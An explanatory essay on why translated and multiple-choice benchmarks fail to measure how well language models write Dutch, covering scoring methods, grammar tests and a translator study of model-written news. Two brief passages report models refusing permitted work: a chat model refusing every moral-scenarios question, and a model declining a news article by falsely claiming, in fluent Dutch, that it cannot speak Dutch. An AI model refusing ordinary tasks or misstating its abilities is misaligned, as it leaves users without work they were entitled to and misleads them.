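# Why translated and multiple-choice benchmarks miss fluency in Dutch and other languages

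## Dutch language tests and what fluency means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The best-known models learned mostly from English, and many also work in other languages, with varying success. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, so every model is tested and scored the same way.

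Dutch has some 24 million speakers, but *MTEB-NL and E5-NL* (2025), a paper on Dutch models for tasks such as text search, describes Dutch benchmarks as scarce. In nearly all of the existing ones, the model answers by picking a letter or a label, and some are English tests translated into Dutch. Such a test can show that a model understood a question in Dutch, but it gives little sign of whether the model could write decent Dutch.

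### Reading Dutch and writing Dutch

Benchmarks differ in the kind of output they require. In a classification task, the model picks from a fixed set of labels, such as *positive* or *negative* for a book review. Multiple choice is the most familiar kind of classification, usually with the letters A to D as labels. In open generation, the model writes its own text, such as a summary, an email or an answer in full sentences.

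Fluency is how far a text reads as if a competent native speaker wrote it. It includes grammar, idiom and register. Two constructed examples show errors of idiom and register. *Dat maakt geen zin* is grammatical, but it is a word-for-word translation of the English "that makes no sense", and a Dutch speaker would say *dat slaat nergens op*. A letter to a judge that uses the informal *je* instead of the polite *u* can be grammatical and idiomatic but still be in the wrong register.

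Fluency can also come apart from the other things people want from an answer. The cases below are constructed too.

- Correctness: *De hoofdstad van Australië is Sydney* ("The capital of Australia is Sydney") is faultless Dutch, and false.
- Helpfulness: someone asks in Dutch how to renew a passport, and the model replies *Een paspoort is een officieel reisdocument* ("A passport is an official travel document"). The reply is fluent and true, and the person still has no idea where to go.
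- Comprehension: a model reads the review *Na twintig bladzijden heb ik het boek weggelegd* ("After twenty pages I put the book away") and correctly picks the label *negatief*. Asked for a reason, it writes *De lezer heeft gestopt omdat hij niet vond het boek leuk*. The model has understood the review. But the auxiliary verb is wrong (*is gestopt*), and the verb in the second clause stands where English would put it. Dutch needs *omdat hij het boek niet leuk vond*.

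The comprehension case matters most for Dutch testing, because a benchmark that records only the label gives this model full marks.

Human raters can judge these qualities separately when asked to. In *Results of Crowdsourcing Human Evaluation of Synthetic Simplification*, Vandeghinste, Vanroy and van Doeselaar had members of the public rate machine-made simplifications of Dutch sentences separately on fluency, clarity, accuracy and complexity, and collected nearly 25,000 responses from 384 people. *Human Evaluation of Automated Text Simplification through Crowdsourcing*, which describes the project before its website opened, gives the fluency question as "is the sentence written in correct Dutch?" and bases accuracy on whether the simplified sentence keeps the original meaning. That question tests grammar better than idiom or register, so it is somewhat narrower than the definition above.

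A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability its users take it to measure. A spelling test, for example, is a valid measure of spelling but not of eloquence. *Fietje* (Vanroy, 2024) leaves out one word-tagging benchmark partly because it requires answers in JSON, a strict data format. A model trained on little JSON would score badly however good its Dutch was, and Vanroy wondered whether such a test measures language skill or "JSON-production prowess".

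### Vanroy's criticism, 2023 to 2024

Bram Vanroy works at KU Leuven and the Dutch Language Institute and has built several open models for Dutch. He made one of them, Fietje, by taking Phi 2, a small English-centred Microsoft model, and training it further on 28 billion tokens (word fragments) of Dutch. His complaint about the available tests comes from having to use them to rank models like this.

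It goes back to Vanroy (2023), in *Language Resources for Dutch Large Language Modelling*, which came with a public leaderboard. The leaderboard ranked models on four English multiple-choice tests in machine-translated Dutch versions:

- ARC, with science questions from school exams
- HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene
- MMLU, with knowledge questions from 57 subjects
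- TruthfulQA, with questions that invite common misconceptions

Vanroy used translations because, as far as he knew, nobody had made a Dutch benchmark for models that generate text. He cautioned that the scores on his leaderboard concerned reasoning, truthfulness and coverage of tasks, "not language coverage nor fluency in language generation".

He was partly worried about the translation. Machine-translated items may contain English word order, literal translations and English-flavoured vocabulary, which translation scholars call translationese. Since Dutch is closely related to English, he suspected that models trained mainly on English might do better on such items than on Dutch written by a Dutch person. He thought only carefully made Dutch tests could settle the question.

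The answer format also worried Vanroy. Models rarely write full answers on these tests, even though how natural the answers sound determines whether people keep using an assistant. He gave two plausible reasons why test makers accept this. Judging naturalness requires human raters or a stronger model to grade the weaker one, which he called a circular problem. People who work on English also tend to assume that models already write it well, but that assumption fails for models that learned English first and Dutch later. When he talked with such models, he found invented words, wrong word order, wrong plurals, and replies that switched out of Dutch after a few hundred tokens. He acknowledged that no user experiment or linguistic analysis yet supported these impressions.

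Vanroy wrote in the December 2024 Fietje paper that most existing benchmarks for Dutch and many other languages are translated, are "simply" classification problems that do not measure fluency, and/or are "not localized to the intricacies of Dutch language culture". Localisation means adapting the content of a test to the people who speak the language, whereas translation changes only the wording. For example, a question about American state law is still about American state law, however well it is translated into Dutch.

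The paper's own evaluation only partly addresses this criticism. Vanroy chose five tests and kept machine-translated ones to a minimum, leaving out HellaSwag and a translated question-answering set partly for that reason. Three of the five use text that people originally wrote in Dutch. But all five are classification tasks, and he said the available benchmarks lacked good measures of fluency. He advised choosing a model based on its intended use, not on the reported numbers alone.

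### The stock of Dutch tests

Besides Vanroy's suite, three collections account for much of the testing of Dutch models.

The oldest is the Dutch Model Benchmark, which de Vries, Wieling and Nissim presented in *DUMB* (2023). It has nine tasks, four of them new to Dutch at the time. They tested it on 14 encoder models, which label or tag text but do not write it. They saw DUMB as a step towards a framework for generative models, which they considered harder to build because prompts and outputs vary so much. According to K-Dutch's *Language Modeling*, a page from a Dutch language-resources wiki, DUMB's suitability for large generative models is yet to be determined.

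EuroEval, called ScandEval until early 2025, is a leaderboard for a growing number of European languages. Its release notes, collected up to August 2025 in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of euroeval*, separate official datasets, which count towards the leaderboard, from unofficial ones, which run only on request. According to the notes, the prompts allow models to answer only with the labels in text classification and only with a, b, c or d in multiple choice.

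The newest collection is the City of Amsterdam's *From Values to Benchmarks*, in which Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models for use in Dutch government, on qualities that an advisory board of city staff helped to choose. They preferred tests made in Dutch or checked by human translators, and used machine translation where neither existed. For factual knowledge, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o translate 100-question versions of MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, and told the models "Only answer A, B, C or D". These are three of the four tests on Vanroy's 2023 leaderboard, which also used machine translation.

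The table lists the tests in these collections, including EuroEval's official Dutch datasets as of August 2025 and several of its unofficial ones. "Native" means the items were first written in Dutch.

| Test | Collection | Origin | Answer format | Must the model write Dutch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lassy (parts of speech) | DUMB | native | one of 218 tags per word | no |
| SoNaR-1 (names) | DUMB | native | one of 7 labels per word | no |
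| WiC-NL (word senses) | DUMB | native | same sense or different | no |
| DPR (what a pronoun refers to) | DUMB | native | yes or no | no |
| COPA-NL (cause and effect) | DUMB | translated and corrected | one of two sentences | no |
| SICK-NL (whether one sentence follows from another) | DUMB | translated | one of three labels | no |
| DALC (abusive tweets) | DUMB | native | one of three labels | no |
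| DBRD (book reviews) | DUMB, EuroEval, Fietje | native | positive or negative | no |
| SQuAD-NL (reading comprehension) | DUMB, EuroEval | translated, test items corrected | a fragment of the passage | no, it copies |
| MultiWikiQA (reading comprehension) | EuroEval (unofficial) | Wikipedia articles, questions by a model | a fragment of the passage | no, it copies |
| CoNLL-nl (names) | EuroEval | native | the names in a text, sorted by type | no, it copies |
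| ScaLA-nl (acceptable sentences) | EuroEval | native | acceptable or not | no |
| Dutch CoLA (acceptable sentences) | Fietje, EuroEval (unofficial) | native | acceptable or not | no |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | EuroEval | translated | multiple choice | no |
| GoldenSwag (common sense) | EuroEval (unofficial) | translated | multiple choice | no |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | EuroEval (unofficial) | translated | multiple choice | no |
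| XLWIC-NL (word senses) | Fietje | native | same sense or different | no |
| ARC (school science) | Fietje, Amsterdam, EuroEval (unofficial) | translated | multiple choice | no |
| Global MMLU (knowledge) | Fietje | translated and corrected | multiple choice | no |
| MMLU (knowledge) | EuroEval, Amsterdam | translated | multiple choice | no |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Amsterdam | translated | multiple choice | no |
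| Dutch BBQ (stereotypes) | Amsterdam | translated and adapted | one of the given answers | no |
| BZK Social Bias (hiring) | Amsterdam | native | a hiring decision | no |
| HonestcityBench (admitting limits) | Amsterdam | Dutch prompts by models, corrected by hand | free text | yes |
| Municipal texts, Duidelijke Taal (simplification) | Amsterdam | native originals | free text | yes |
| CNN/Daily Mail, XSum (summarisation) | Amsterdam | translated | free text | yes |
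| WikiLingua-nl (summarisation) | EuroEval | translated by people | free text | yes |

Translated benchmarks described as "corrected" vary widely in how much correction they received. For COPA-NL, de Vries and colleagues translated every item with Google Translate, then corrected the whole set in two passes, one for the individual sentences and one for whether each pair still fitted its label. For SQuAD-NL, eight bachelor's students corrected the test portion as part of their theses, but the much larger training portion was not checked this way. Global MMLU is harder to classify because Vanroy describes the Dutch part as machine translation that people then edited, but his discussion groups it with ARC among the machine-translated benchmarks.

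Vanroy's claim that most benchmarks are translated needs qualifying, because six of DUMB's nine tasks and three of the five in the Fietje suite are native. These native tests mostly concern words, grammar and sentiment. Most tests of knowledge and reasoning are translated, and developers tend to put those scores first when they announce a model. The "and/or" in his sentence is therefore important, since a Dutch test often avoids one of the faults but has another.

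*Dutch CoLA* (Abdi, Brouwer and colleagues) comes closer to testing fluency than most benchmarks. It takes sentences from published descriptions of Dutch grammar, along with expert labels for whether each is acceptable. For example, *Een emmer pieren krioelt door elkaar* ("A bucket of worms is squirming about") is labelled acceptable, but the same sentence with the plural verb *krioelen* is not. *BLiMP-NL* (Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues) applies the same principle on a larger scale, with 8,400 pairs of a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical one, covering 22 syntactic phenomena. Both use original Dutch rather than translations, and both test knowledge of the language itself. But neither requires a model to write Dutch, and a person can spot a wrong verb in someone else's sentence and still write stiff prose.

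The clearest exceptions are three tasks in the Amsterdam framework that require the model to write. For simplification, Samson and colleagues used 1,311 pairs of complex and simple sentences from the city's own communications, together with part of Duidelijke Taal ("Clear Language"), the set behind the crowd ratings described earlier. The Instituut voor de Nederlandse Taal, the Dutch Language Institute, took the original sentences for that set's 6,986 pairs from Dutch websites because it reasoned that websites address the general public. A model wrote the simplified versions, however, so part of the reference text is machine-written Dutch. For summarisation, the Amsterdam team found no good Dutch material and had English news articles translated. The third task, HonestcityBench, consists of 530 prompts that a model should answer by admitting a limitation, such as outdated information or a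 false premise.

EuroEval also has a Dutch summarisation task, WikiLingua-nl. But a task can require a model to write without scoring how well it writes. The Amsterdam team scored summaries and simplifications by automatically comparing them with reference texts. It had three language models judge whether the honesty replies acknowledged the model's limits, so a clumsily written reply passes if it is candid.

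### Why translated multiple choice is popular

The plainest reason to translate tests rather than write them in Dutch is cost. In 2023 Vanroy paid about $19 to have GPT-3.5-turbo translate 15,000 instructions and replies into Dutch as training data. At that rate, translating the 7,787 questions of ARC would cost roughly ten dollars, assuming items of similar length. Native tests take people's time. Nine students and a supervisor made Dutch CoLA as a group project, and the simplification ratings needed hundreds of volunteers, whom the organisers motivated with scores, streaks and a ranking of users.

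Multiple-choice tests are also easier to score. When the only permitted answers are four letters, a script can compare them with the key, and nobody has to read them. Vanroy's software for the Fietje paper also blocks every output except the allowed labels, so the answers don't need cleaning up. Automatic scoring made it practical for him to run each of five tests five times on each of 14 models, which would have meant a great deal of reading if the answers had been essays.

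Translated tests also make it easier to compare languages. The machine translations behind the 2023 leaderboard exist for 26 languages, so a developer can run the same questions in Dutch and the other languages and compare the results. A test built from Dutch book reviews has no exact counterpart in other languages. Native material can also be hard to share. *MTEB-NL and E5-NL* notes that restrictive licences prevent public distribution of many DUMB datasets.

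Because Dutch has so few native tests of knowledge and reasoning, the standard suggestion is still to translate benchmarks from other languages. CEDA's online list *Dutch Benchmarks* calls translating specific benchmarks "a path that is worth exploring". That is reasonable advice for someone who wants to know whether a model can answer science questions in Dutch, provided the translation is sound.

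## What a multiple-choice or classification score records

Several Dutch test suites include a translated version of ARC, the school science test, so an ARC-style question is a reasonable example to follow from prompt to score. The question below is made up, except for the last line, which follows the template Vanroy used to evaluate Fietje.

```
Welk gas halen planten uit de lucht om suiker te maken?
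A. zuurstof
B. koolstofdioxide
C. stikstof
D. waterstof
Antwoord met 'A', 'B', 'C' of 'D'.
```

The question is which gas plants take from the air to make sugar, and the options are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and hydrogen. A model splits this text into tokens and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and only four of them are the answer letters.

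Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.10 to B, which is the right answer, 0.04 to A, and 0.03 each to C and D. The remaining 0.80 goes to the start of an English sentence, such as "Plants take in carbon dioxide". Whether the model gets the item right depends on how the test software turns these probabilities into an answer, and there are four common ways to do that.

### From probabilities to an answer

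The cheapest method is to compare the probabilities of the letters, because it needs only one prediction per question. With x for the prompt:

```
predicted answer = the letter L in {A, B, C, D} with the highest p(L | x)
```

B wins with 0.10 against 0.04, so the item counts as correct. To see how strongly the model prefers B among the letters, divide by the total for all four:

```
q(B) = p(B | x) / [p(A | x) + p(B | x) + p(C | x) + p(D | x)]
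     = 0.10 / 0.20
     = 0.50
```

The model would usually have answered in English, but the score doesn't reflect this, because multiplying all four letter probabilities by the same number doesn't change q. A model that gives the letters 0.20, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.15, and never writes anything else, gets the same result. So does a model that gives 0.80 to the start of a good Dutch sentence, such as *Planten halen koolstofdioxide uit de lucht*. Anyone talking to these three models would notice the difference immediately. Restricting the probabilities to the four letters removes that difference before the software checks the answer key.

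Benchmarks ranked the options by probability because base models such as GPT-3, which have learned only to continue text, follow instructions so poorly that nobody could interpret their free answers, according to *Look at the Text* (2024), a paper on multiple-choice scoring. Chat models do follow instructions, but the letter they give the highest probability may not be the option they choose in their reply.

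*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the top-ranked letter with the option in the written reply for six chat models on the English MMLU. The two differed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and on 51.4% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which scored 41.0% on its replies and 34.9% on its letters. In its written replies, the Llama model refused every question in the moral scenarios subject, yet letter scoring still gave it marks there. These models date from 2023, and the larger ones had fewer mismatches, so the gap may well be smaller for current models.

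Test software can also ignore the letters and compare the answers themselves. It places each option after the prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, a₁ to aₙ:

```
log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + ... + log p(aₙ | x, a₁, ..., aₙ₋₁)

length-normalised score = log P(a | x) / n
```

Each extra token lowers the total, so without the division by n, long answers are at a disadvantage. The division can change which answer wins. Suppose *zuurstof* takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.20 and 0.50, and *koolstofdioxide* takes four, with probabilities 0.15, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.90. The products are 0.100 and 0.097, so the wrong answer, *zuurstof*, narrowly wins. The average log-probabilities per token are −1.15 and −0.58, so the right answer, *koolstofdioxide*, wins clearly after the division.

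The number of tokens in a Dutch word depends on the model. Vanroy counted an average of 2.05 tokens per word of Dutch Wikipedia for the English-centred Phi 2, and 1.41 for Tweety, which has a vocabulary suited to Dutch. The same four options can therefore have different token counts in two models, which makes normalised scores a little harder to compare across models.

Comparing full answers does measure some Dutch, because the model has to assign probabilities to Dutch words. But the model doesn't write those words itself, and if a translator left a clumsy phrase in one of the options, that also affects that option's score.

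In constrained decoding the model does generate something, but only from a list of permitted outputs. Before each token, the software sets the probability of everything outside the list to zero and rescales the rest so that it adds up to 1. For labels of one token, the result is the q calculated above, so B comes out with 0.50. For a label y of several tokens, the software repeats the rescaling at each step:

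```
q(y | x) = the product, over the tokens y₁ ... yₙ, of
           p(yₜ | x, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁) / [total probability of the tokens permitted at step t]
```

If the model's vocabulary splits the labels *positief* and *negatief* into *pos-itief* and *neg-atief*, the first fragment determines the answer. After *pos*, the software permits only *itief*, so the rescaled probability of that fragment is 1, whatever probability the model originally gave it. The output is a correctly spelled Dutch word, but the software determined most of the spelling.

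The remaining method lets the model write a reply freely, and then a parser, a piece of software that extracts the chosen option, turns the reply into an answer:

```
reply r = text generated by the model from x
predicted answer = parser(r)
```

The model writes its own sentences only in this setup, and the parser discards them. Even finding the chosen option can be difficult. On replies to English opinion-survey questions, Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching identified the chosen option in only 55% of cases, while a classifier they trained on hand-labelled replies reached 99%. A better parser finds the option more reliably but still doesn't assess the language. If the example model replies "Plants take in carbon dioxide", a good parser returns B and the item counts as correct. A reply in faulty Dutch that names the right gas would also count as correct.

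Test makers also have practical reasons to discourage full-sentence answers. In *Encoder vs Decoder*, Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024) adapt EuroEval, then called ScandEval, to generative models. When they changed the reading comprehension cue from "Answer" to "Answer in max 3 words", scores improved drastically, because many chat models had been opening with phrases like "The answer is". The Dutch prompt has the same instruction, *Antwoord in max 3 woorden*.

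For base models, Vanroy ends the multiple-choice prompt with *Het antwoord is* ("The answer is"), so the model only has to add a letter to complete the Dutch sentence he wrote.

### Sampled labels in the Fietje evaluation

Vanroy scored all five tests in the Fietje paper with constrained decoding, using the open-source library Outlines. The software drew one of the valid labels at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one.

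The temperature setting controls such draws. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between probabilities, while a temperature of 1 leaves them as the model calculated them. Vanroy used temperature 1, didn't exclude unlikely labels, and ran every test five times.

On the plant question, this means that the example model gets B half the time. Over five runs, it should score 2.5 out of 5 on average, where always taking the top letter would give it 5 out of 5. For a whole test of N items, with yᵢ for the correct label of item i:

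```
sampling:          expected accuracy = (1/N) × the sum of qᵢ(yᵢ) over all items
taking the top:    accuracy = (1/N) × the number of items where yᵢ has the highest qᵢ
```

The first formula follows from the fact that each draw is right with probability qᵢ(yᵢ) and wrong otherwise. An item therefore contributes the probability of its right label, and not a plain hit or miss. (Vanroy reports weighted F1, which balances missed items against false alarms for each label and then averages over the labels. For F1, the equality is only approximate.)

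Taking a model's top label and sampling a label can produce very different scores. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.55 on every item of a two-label test, taking the top label scores 100%, while sampling scores about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The sampled score depends on both how often the model favors the right label and how strongly it favors one label over the other. I expect chat models to favor one label more strongly than base models do, since their makers train them to commit to an answer, and this may account for part of the chat models' lead in the Fietje results. A sampled score is also not comparable with one from a leaderboard that takes the top answer.

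Vanroy treats a wide confidence interval over the five runs as a sign that the model is unsure. That is right in principle, but on a long test even a model that is completely unsure gets a score that looks precise. The book review test has 2,224 items. If a model were at 50/50 on every review, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 for a model that is 99% sure of every label. The interval also leaves out the effect of prompt wording, and Vanroy notes as a limitation that he used only one prompt per task.

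Sampling therefore adds information about the model's certainty but not about its Dutch, because Outlines removes everything except the labels before sampling.

### Models that don't write and still score well

If a label test measured how well a model writes, a model that isn't built to write should do badly on it. We can check this with the comparison by Nielsen and colleagues.

They compared decoders with encoders. Decoders are generative models, such as GPT-4 and Llama, that produce text token by token. Encoders, such as BERT and its Dutch relatives BERTje and RobBERT, take in a whole text at once and turn it into numbers that represent its meaning. To use an encoder as a classifier, developers add a small output layer with one output per label and train it on labelled examples. The classifier can then choose between labels such as *positief* and *negatief*, but it can't explain its choice.

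Nielsen and colleagues tested both kinds in eight languages, including Dutch, on four tasks: finding names, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They ran each model ten times per dataset. Their summary score is 1 for a model that is best, or tied for best, on everything, and every additional point means that the model is on average one standard deviation further behind. Lower is therefore better. These are some of the Dutch results:

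| Model | Type | Dutch score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | encoder | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | generative | 1.69 |
| RobBERT-2022 | encoder | 1.78 |
| Llama 3 70B | generative | 1.84 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | generative | 2.14 |
| Mistral 7B | generative | 2.77 |

The top-ranked model, multilingual-e5-large, is designed for tasks like text search. RobBERT-2022, a Dutch encoder, ranked above Llama 3 70B, which is hundreds of times its size.

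The comparison was uneven because the encoders trained on 1,024 labelled examples per task, while the Dutch prompts for the generative models contained between 4 and 12. Results also varied by language, with generative models taking the top three places in Danish and leading in Swedish. Across languages, generative models tended to do better at answering questions and worse at finding names and judging grammar. All of these models are now old, so today's generative models might well win in Dutch too.

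I still don't think these tests measure writing. multilingual-e5-large came first even though it can't generate text, so a model can do well on the four tasks without being able to write a paragraph of Dutch. The same goes for the book reviews in the Fietje suite. The best published result that Vanroy cites is 95.14, from a fine-tuned encoder, just above the 94.38 of the best generative model he tested.

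Although these scores don't measure writing quality, generative models with higher scores might still write better Dutch, for instance because more Dutch training data helps with both. Finding out whether they do requires someone to rate their writing.

### Tests of grammar

The best counterexample to this argument is a grammar test, because knowing whether a Dutch sentence is well formed is much closer to fluency than knowing which gas plants absorb. Three native Dutch resources test grammar in this way.

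*Dutch CoLA* is modeled on an English test from *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). Native speakers rarely produce unacceptable sentences in ordinary speech or writing, so the English test uses examples that linguists constructed to argue about grammar. The linguists had already judged whether these sentences were acceptable, and each one usually isolates a single construction. The Dutch version draws on eight volumes of *Syntax of Dutch* and one other book on Dutch syntax. It has 19,893 sentences for training, 2,400 for validation and 2,400 for testing. A separate set contains another 1,199 sentences that the linguists had marked as doubtful.

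In the Fietje evaluation, the model is prompted to classify each *Dutch CoLA* text as *grammaticaal* or *ongrammaticaal*, and Outlines restricts its answer to those two words. The scoring is therefore the same as for the book reviews, although the content is Dutch grammar.

The two other resources use minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. *Evaluating the Linguistic Knowledge of Dutch Large Language Models* (Pestel and Alhama, 2024) describes a challenge set that covers 13 grammatical phenomena and is based on the *Algemene Nederlandse Spraakkunst* (ANS), a standard reference grammar of Dutch. Pestel and Alhama took 2 to 10 pairs per phenomenon from the ANS website and planned to reach 50 per phenomenon by generating more with ChatGPT and revising them by hand. BLiMP-NL, from Suijkerbuijk and colleagues, is larger and has more detailed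 human ratings.

A minimal pair needs neither a question nor a label. The software calculates the probability of each whole sentence, with the same sum of log-probabilities as for full answers above, and checks which is higher:

```
the model passes a pair if P(grammatical sentence) > P(ungrammatical sentence)
accuracy = the share of pairs that the model passes
```

One BLiMP-NL pair, shortened here, contrasts *Vorig jaar heeft Roos veel ruimtes gedecoreerd* with *Vorig jaar Roos heeft veel ruimtes gedecoreerd*. Dutch puts the verb second, and the faulty version follows the order of the English "Last year Roos has". Vanroy complained about this sort of mistake in English-trained models. A generative model writes using these same probabilities, so a model that prefers the faulty version is likely to produce such sentences. Failing a minimal pair is therefore real evidence of bad Dutch, unlike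 getting the plant question wrong.

Sentence probability also depends on things other than grammar, such as how rare the words are. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues therefore recommend a corrected score, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR:

```
SLOR = [log P(sentence) − log P(its tokens, each by its overall frequency)] / number of tokens
```

The subtraction removes the effect of word frequency, and the division corrects for length. With SLOR, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.91 for a Dutch GPT-2 model and from 0.91 to 0.86 for GEITje 7B. Some of the original passes apparently came from word frequency.

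Passing these tests is weaker evidence about fluency than failing them. BERTje, an encoder with 109 million parameters, and the Dutch GPT-2, with 774 million, had the best overall results on BLiMP-NL. The 7-billion-parameter GEITje models were close behind, and the larger LLaMA models did no better. A simple baseline that scores a sentence from the frequencies of sequences of up to five words also did well on some phenomena. *Evaluating Dutch Speakers and Large Language Models on Standard Dutch* (2025) reports that encoders were almost perfect on the ANS set. For English, *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) had already reported that simple word-sequence models predicted human judgments as well as neural networks did, even though text generated by such simple models becomes incoherent within a sentence or two.

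Some grammar tests are too easy or test unrealistic errors. *DaLA* (Barmina, Norman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 9 of 11 models scored 100% on the Danish part of *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which covers 101 languages with minimal pairs about agreement. It also criticises ScaLA, the method behind EuroEval's official Dutch grammar test. ScaLA makes ungrammatical sentences by deleting a word or swapping two, and few people make mistakes like that.

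For Danish, a broader set replaced this one. It adds 14 kinds of error, based on a list of common problems from Danish language authorities, and was 6% harder for models on average. The new errors are mostly ones that native Danes make, like confusing *ligge* ("lie") with *lægge* ("lay"), but a model that learned English first may have other weaknesses, such as English word order or invented words.

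### Judging a sentence and writing one

A model could pass even a hard, well-made grammar test and still write poorly. Like scoring by answer letters, the minimal-pair rule compares only the given options, here two sentences, and ignores everything else the model might write. Suppose a model gives the good sentence a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the bad one 10⁻²². It passes because the good sentence is a hundred times more likely, but it would almost never write either one. It might instead write a third sentence with a mistake that the test doesn't cover.

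Much of fluency isn't grammar, either. A grammar test should accept both *Dat maakt geen zin* and a letter that calls a judge *je*. A model could pass every pair in BLiMP-NL and still write Dutch that reads like a translation.

The tests consist of single sentences, but people mostly want longer texts. If a model makes a mistake in one sentence out of twenty, a letter of twenty sentences has a 64% chance of containing at least one. A test score can't supply that error rate, because test makers choose constructions for their grammatical interest. How often a mistake appears in real text depends on how often the construction does, and Suijkerbuijk and colleagues say they have no frequency data for theirs. A one-sentence test also can't detect the problem Vanroy saw in replies that switched out of Dutch partway through.

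A model can also write decently but do poorly when asked to judge sentences. When Suijkerbuijk and colleagues compared the probabilities that GEITje's chat version gave to the two sentences in each pair, the correct one was more probable in 90% of pairs. When they showed it both sentences and asked in Dutch which one was correct, it got 68% right. Another chat model, GEITje Ultra, scored 91% on the first test and 53% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. Yet Vanroy describes the GEITje models as among the few small models that were fluent in Dutch in early 2024.

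These numbers depend heavily on the prompt, so *BLiMP-NL* advises against prompting. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* describes a similar dispute over GPT-3. Dentella and colleagues (2023) prompted the model and found its grammar lacking, but Hu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same data using the model's probabilities and found close agreement with human judgments.

The Fietje evaluation of *Dutch CoLA* prompts the model to judge whether sentences are acceptable, using a single wording of the question. A low score could therefore mean that the model's grammar is weak or just that it had trouble with the question.

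Fluent speakers don't always agree with the answer key, so a native speaker can lose points on a test of native competence. This is another reason to treat judging sentences and writing them as separate skills. In the BLiMP-NL study, native speakers rated sentences from 1 to 7. For one rare construction, the parasitic gap, they rated the "ungrammatical" sentences almost as high as the grammatical ones. *Evaluating Dutch Speakers and Large Language Models on Standard Dutch* also found mismatches between the reference grammar and the Dutch that people actually use, and *Dutch CoLA* lists this as a limitation of its own labels.

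### Uses that need only a label

Classification tests are still useful. Understanding Dutch matters in itself, and an assistant that writes well but misreads the question doesn't help much. Excluding the model's prose is also partly deliberate. When testing whether a model knows which gas plants absorb, it's fair to ignore whether the answer is polite, written as a full sentence or in the requested format.

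Many real systems also need only the label. A city might want to sort incoming complaints by department, a publisher to filter abusive comments, and an archive to find personal names in old documents. The developer can use constrained decoding in production as well, so the example model's tendency to answer in English would never affect users. Vanroy makes the same distinction, noting that a model trained mostly on English may classify Dutch text well, while a conversational assistant needs both comprehension and production.

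For such uses, the encoder results suggest that a small model with a thousand labelled examples can be a serious alternative to a much larger one. But classification scores don't show whether the model the city chose for sorting complaints can also write the replies well.

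## Comparing test scores with the quality of written Dutch

Testing whether models that score well also write well requires benchmark scores and ratings of the prose for the same models, and few studies offer both. The closest is a January 2024 study in which two researchers at KU Leuven had professional translators mark up news articles written by three models. One of the three had just come first on Vanroy's leaderboard of translated tests.

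### What translators found in machine-written news

Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux (2024), in *Exploratory Study on the Impact of English Bias of Generative Large Language Models*, took 50 headlines from VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, and 50 on matching subjects from RTBF, its French-speaking counterpart. They had models write an article for each headline:

- GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time
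- Zephyr 7B Beta, a small open chat model that builds on Mistral 7B and had no special Dutch training
- GEITje Chat V2, which also builds on Mistral 7B but had further training on Dutch (for the Dutch headlines only)

Each model received two prompts. The short one only asked for an article with that title. The long one told the model it was an experienced journalist at the broadcaster and a native speaker of the language. With an extra run of GEITje at a higher temperature, this produced 550 articles.

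The translators, native speakers experienced in translating from English, did not know which model had written each text. They sorted problems into nine categories, such as grammar mistakes, strange constructions and words that don't exist. For most categories, they also noted whether the problem clearly came from English, possibly did, or had no clear link to it.

The Dutch results rest on the judgment of one translator, who marked all the Dutch articles. As a check, two other native speakers marked 21 of the same articles. The three flagged 187 passages between them. Any two agreed on whether to flag a passage 73% to 83% of the time, and all three agreed 67% of the time. Pairs agreed on the role of English 63% to 77% of the time, with half credit for near misses. That is decent agreement for such a fuzzy task, but the counts still depend on how strict the marker is. The French translator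 flagged strangely used words 18.4 times per 1,000 tokens, and the Dutch translator only 3.6 times. The totals can therefore be used to compare models within Dutch, but not to compare French with Dutch.

These are the Dutch results. The rates are marks per 1,000 tokens (here, roughly words) with the long prompt.

| | GPT-4 | GEITje Chat V2 | Zephyr 7B Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| All marks | 16.1 | 19.1 | 59 |
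| Invented words | 0.5 | 0.2 | 11 |
| Average article length in tokens | 394 | 170 | 494 |
| Articles entirely in English, long prompt | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Articles entirely in English, short prompt | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

A mark isn't always an error. Some are for English words that Dutch speakers use all the time, and others are for slips the translator thought a person might make too. The translators didn't mark the journalists' own articles, so it's unclear how many marks a good human text would get.

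GEITje did surprisingly well for its size. Excluding remarks that weren't about language, it had 16.2 marks per 1,000 tokens, against 15.5 for GPT-4, a much larger model. Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux conclude that, for linguistic quality, training on a specific language can make up for a model's smaller size. But the rate makes GEITje look somewhat better than it was. Of its 150 articles, 28 had fewer than 50 words, and some merely rephrased the headline. Very short articles leave little room for the inconsistent spelling and vocabulary that the translators noticed in the longer texts. The researchers also had to stop GEITje by hand five times because it kept generating the same paragraphs.

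The study also includes a fluent but useless reply. In response to the long prompt, the model refused to write the article because it didn't speak Dutch, and explained this in faultless Dutch: *Dit is niet mogelijk, aangezien ik een AI-assistent ben die geen Nederlands spreekt*.

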